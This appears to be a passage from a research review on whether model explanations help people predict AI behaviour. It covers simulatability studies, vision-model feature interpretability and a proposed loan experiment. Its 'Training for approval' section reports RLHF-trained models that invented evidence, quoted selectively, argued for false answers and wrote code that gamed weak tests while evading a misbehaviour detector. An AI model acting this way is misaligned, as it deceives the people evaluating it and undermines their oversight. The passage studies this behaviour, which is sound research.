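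Language models making the same kind of predictions improved by 15 to 31 points on average. Part of that improvement may come from the scoring, because the models could decline to guess when they had no explanation. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, so a training method that makes a language model's predictions more accurate may not help people much. CHIVE's reports had already shown that the same explanation can help one language model and mislead another.

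*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to longer outputs. If a model explains that its summary of a news story includes the key event, a reader can expect its summary of another story to do so too, even without being able to predict the wording. Human annotators checked whether GPT-4 Turbo's later outputs contained the items its explanations implied they would. In news summaries, 81 to 89 percent of the items appeared, depending on when the model wrote the explanation, compared with only 51 to 59 percent in medical advice.

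The low medical score may be partly due to the method, because GPT-4 Turbo also divided the explanations into items and did so correctly only 57 percent of the time. But when the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation as it wrote the new output, it included every item. This suggests that the score is low because the model does not keep to its explanations. The annotators checked outputs afterward instead of predicting them, so the study measures how well an attentive reader could predict outputs, not how well people actually do.

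An explanation can also help people predict a model without containing anything specific to that model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave a language model the reasoning that Llama had written for one question about a passage and asked it to predict Llama's answer to another. The reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points, and by an average of 18.2 points when the task was to predict two other models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that was useful whichever model was answering. No people took part, but a study with people also needs to test whether the explanations help predict other models.

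### Recognising what a feature responds to

The largest recent study with people, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), tested how well people understand features inside vision models. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in six models. They collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed about 13,400, from the 377 participants who passed their quality checks. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps showing where it responded. They then either clicked where they thought the feature would respond in a new image or described in words what it represented.

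Two of the models were supervised, meaning they learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose features from captions or from images alone. All the models except the small supervised one were similar in size. In the table, a score of 50 for locating features is no better than guessing, and agreement measures how similarly different people described a feature.

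| Model | Locating features | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, larger | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People understood the foundation models' features less well than those of the larger supervised model. They were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately, so a developer who relied on their confidence would have picked the wrong model.

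Accuracy on standard vision tasks did not predict how easily people understood the features. The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's response was in one part of the image, which correlated at 0.91 with the score for locating features. DINOv3's training explicitly promotes local features, and people located its features better than DINOv2's. This is an encouraging sign that a training objective can make features easier to recognise. But the correlation rests on only six models, and DINOv3 may differ from DINOv2 in other ways, so neither result establishes that locality was the cause.

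Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier test, in which people chose which of two new images would activate a unit. They repeated the test with example images that carried almost no information about the unit. People should have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent on one network and 53.6 percent on another, probably by ruling out the less likely image. The first network had appeared easier to understand in the original test, with a score of 83 percent against 80, but the second did better relative to these baselines. The new tasks avoid this problem, but they still test whether people recognise a feature, not whether people can predict the model's final output.

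### Training for approval

If people often misjudge which explanations help them, rewarding a model for their approval can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually trains a reward model to imitate people's judgments and then trains a language model to get high scores from it.

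In one task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this task with two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage, question and argument in front of them. They earned twice as much for a correct decision.

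The other task was programming. In a pilot study, evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before training (%) | Error rate after (%) | Rise in wrong answers accepted (points) |
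|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 24.1 |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 | 18.3 |

Training made the models' answers hardly any more accurate. After the model was trained with the reward based on arguments, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained model quoted selectively, invented evidence and gave consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for, but they still failed more thorough tests.

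An argument for an answer is a kind of explanation, so these results are directly relevant to training for user agreement. People agreed with the models more often because the arguments had become more persuasive. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, and the rewards were a kind developers commonly use. A detector that identified deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly did no better than chance at identifying these misleading outputs.

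The evaluators had little time and both models were small, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems or to experts with hours to check an answer, who would presumably be harder to fool. But explanations are most useful to people who can't check everything themselves, and the study shows that a model trained to win their approval can fool them.

A reward for accurate predictions of the model's output is harder to earn through persuasion alone, because an explanation that leads the reader to a wrong prediction scores badly. But if the test includes only ordinary cases, on which the model is usually right, an explanation that persuades the reader of the right answer will score as well as one that faithfully describes the model.

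### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows whether an explanation penalty helps people understand a model. An experiment could test this with loan applications, using the version number of the application form as a planted shortcut. In the training data, the version number would duplicate information about repayment already available from income and debt, so a network could ignore it without losing accuracy, as in the earlier example with two identical features.

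Researchers would train networks in three ways:

- without an explanation penalty;
- with a penalty on features that loan officers had marked as irrelevant, including the form version;
- with a penalty on the same number of features, marked at random.

Researchers would train perhaps ten networks of each kind, so that the result didn't depend on one lucky training run, and keep only those whose accuracy on ordinary applications was within one percentage point of the others. For a method such as ExpO, which has no human targets, they could replace the random marks with a general smoothness penalty.

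Each participant would work with a single network, in four steps:

1. Predict its decisions on 16 applications before seeing any of its outputs.
2. Study 16 other applications with the network's decisions. One group would see no explanations, another would see the network's own explanations, and another would see explanations from a different network that had reached the same decisions.
3. Predict its decisions on 32 new applications, without explanations, and give a confidence rating for each.
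4. See its decisions on a further set and say which are wrong.

In half of the applications in the last two steps, the form version would contradict the applicant's income and debt. These shortcut cases matter most, because a person who understands an ordinary network should expect it to follow the form version even when that is unreasonable. Every participant should see the same applications. The researchers would report results separately for decisions the network got right and wrong. Balancing the two for each network, as Hase and Bansal did in their study, would mean testing each network on different applications.

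Explanations from another network are a control, like the borrowed reasoning in Hong and Roth's comparison. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar control for images, in which some participants saw heat maps that contained no information about the model. Participants in that study also saw no explanations during the test.

The predictions from the first step distinguish a change in the model from a change in the user. If people predict the penalized networks better before seeing any outputs, training has moved those networks toward what people expect, which would still be useful to a loan officer. If people improve more after studying a penalized network's decisions without explanations, the network is easier to learn. If its own explanations help more than borrowed ones, they contain information about that particular network. If the networks with random marks do just as well,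 the loan officers' knowledge did not cause the improvement.

The experiment would need far more people than most earlier studies. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, with the usual 80 percent chance of success, takes about 90 people per group. Testing whether explanations help 5 points more with one kind of network than with another takes about 180 per group. Three kinds of network and three kinds of explanation make nine groups, or about 1,600 people, close to the size of the 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues. At the $16 an hour that Colin and colleagues paid, half-hour sessions would cost about $13,000.
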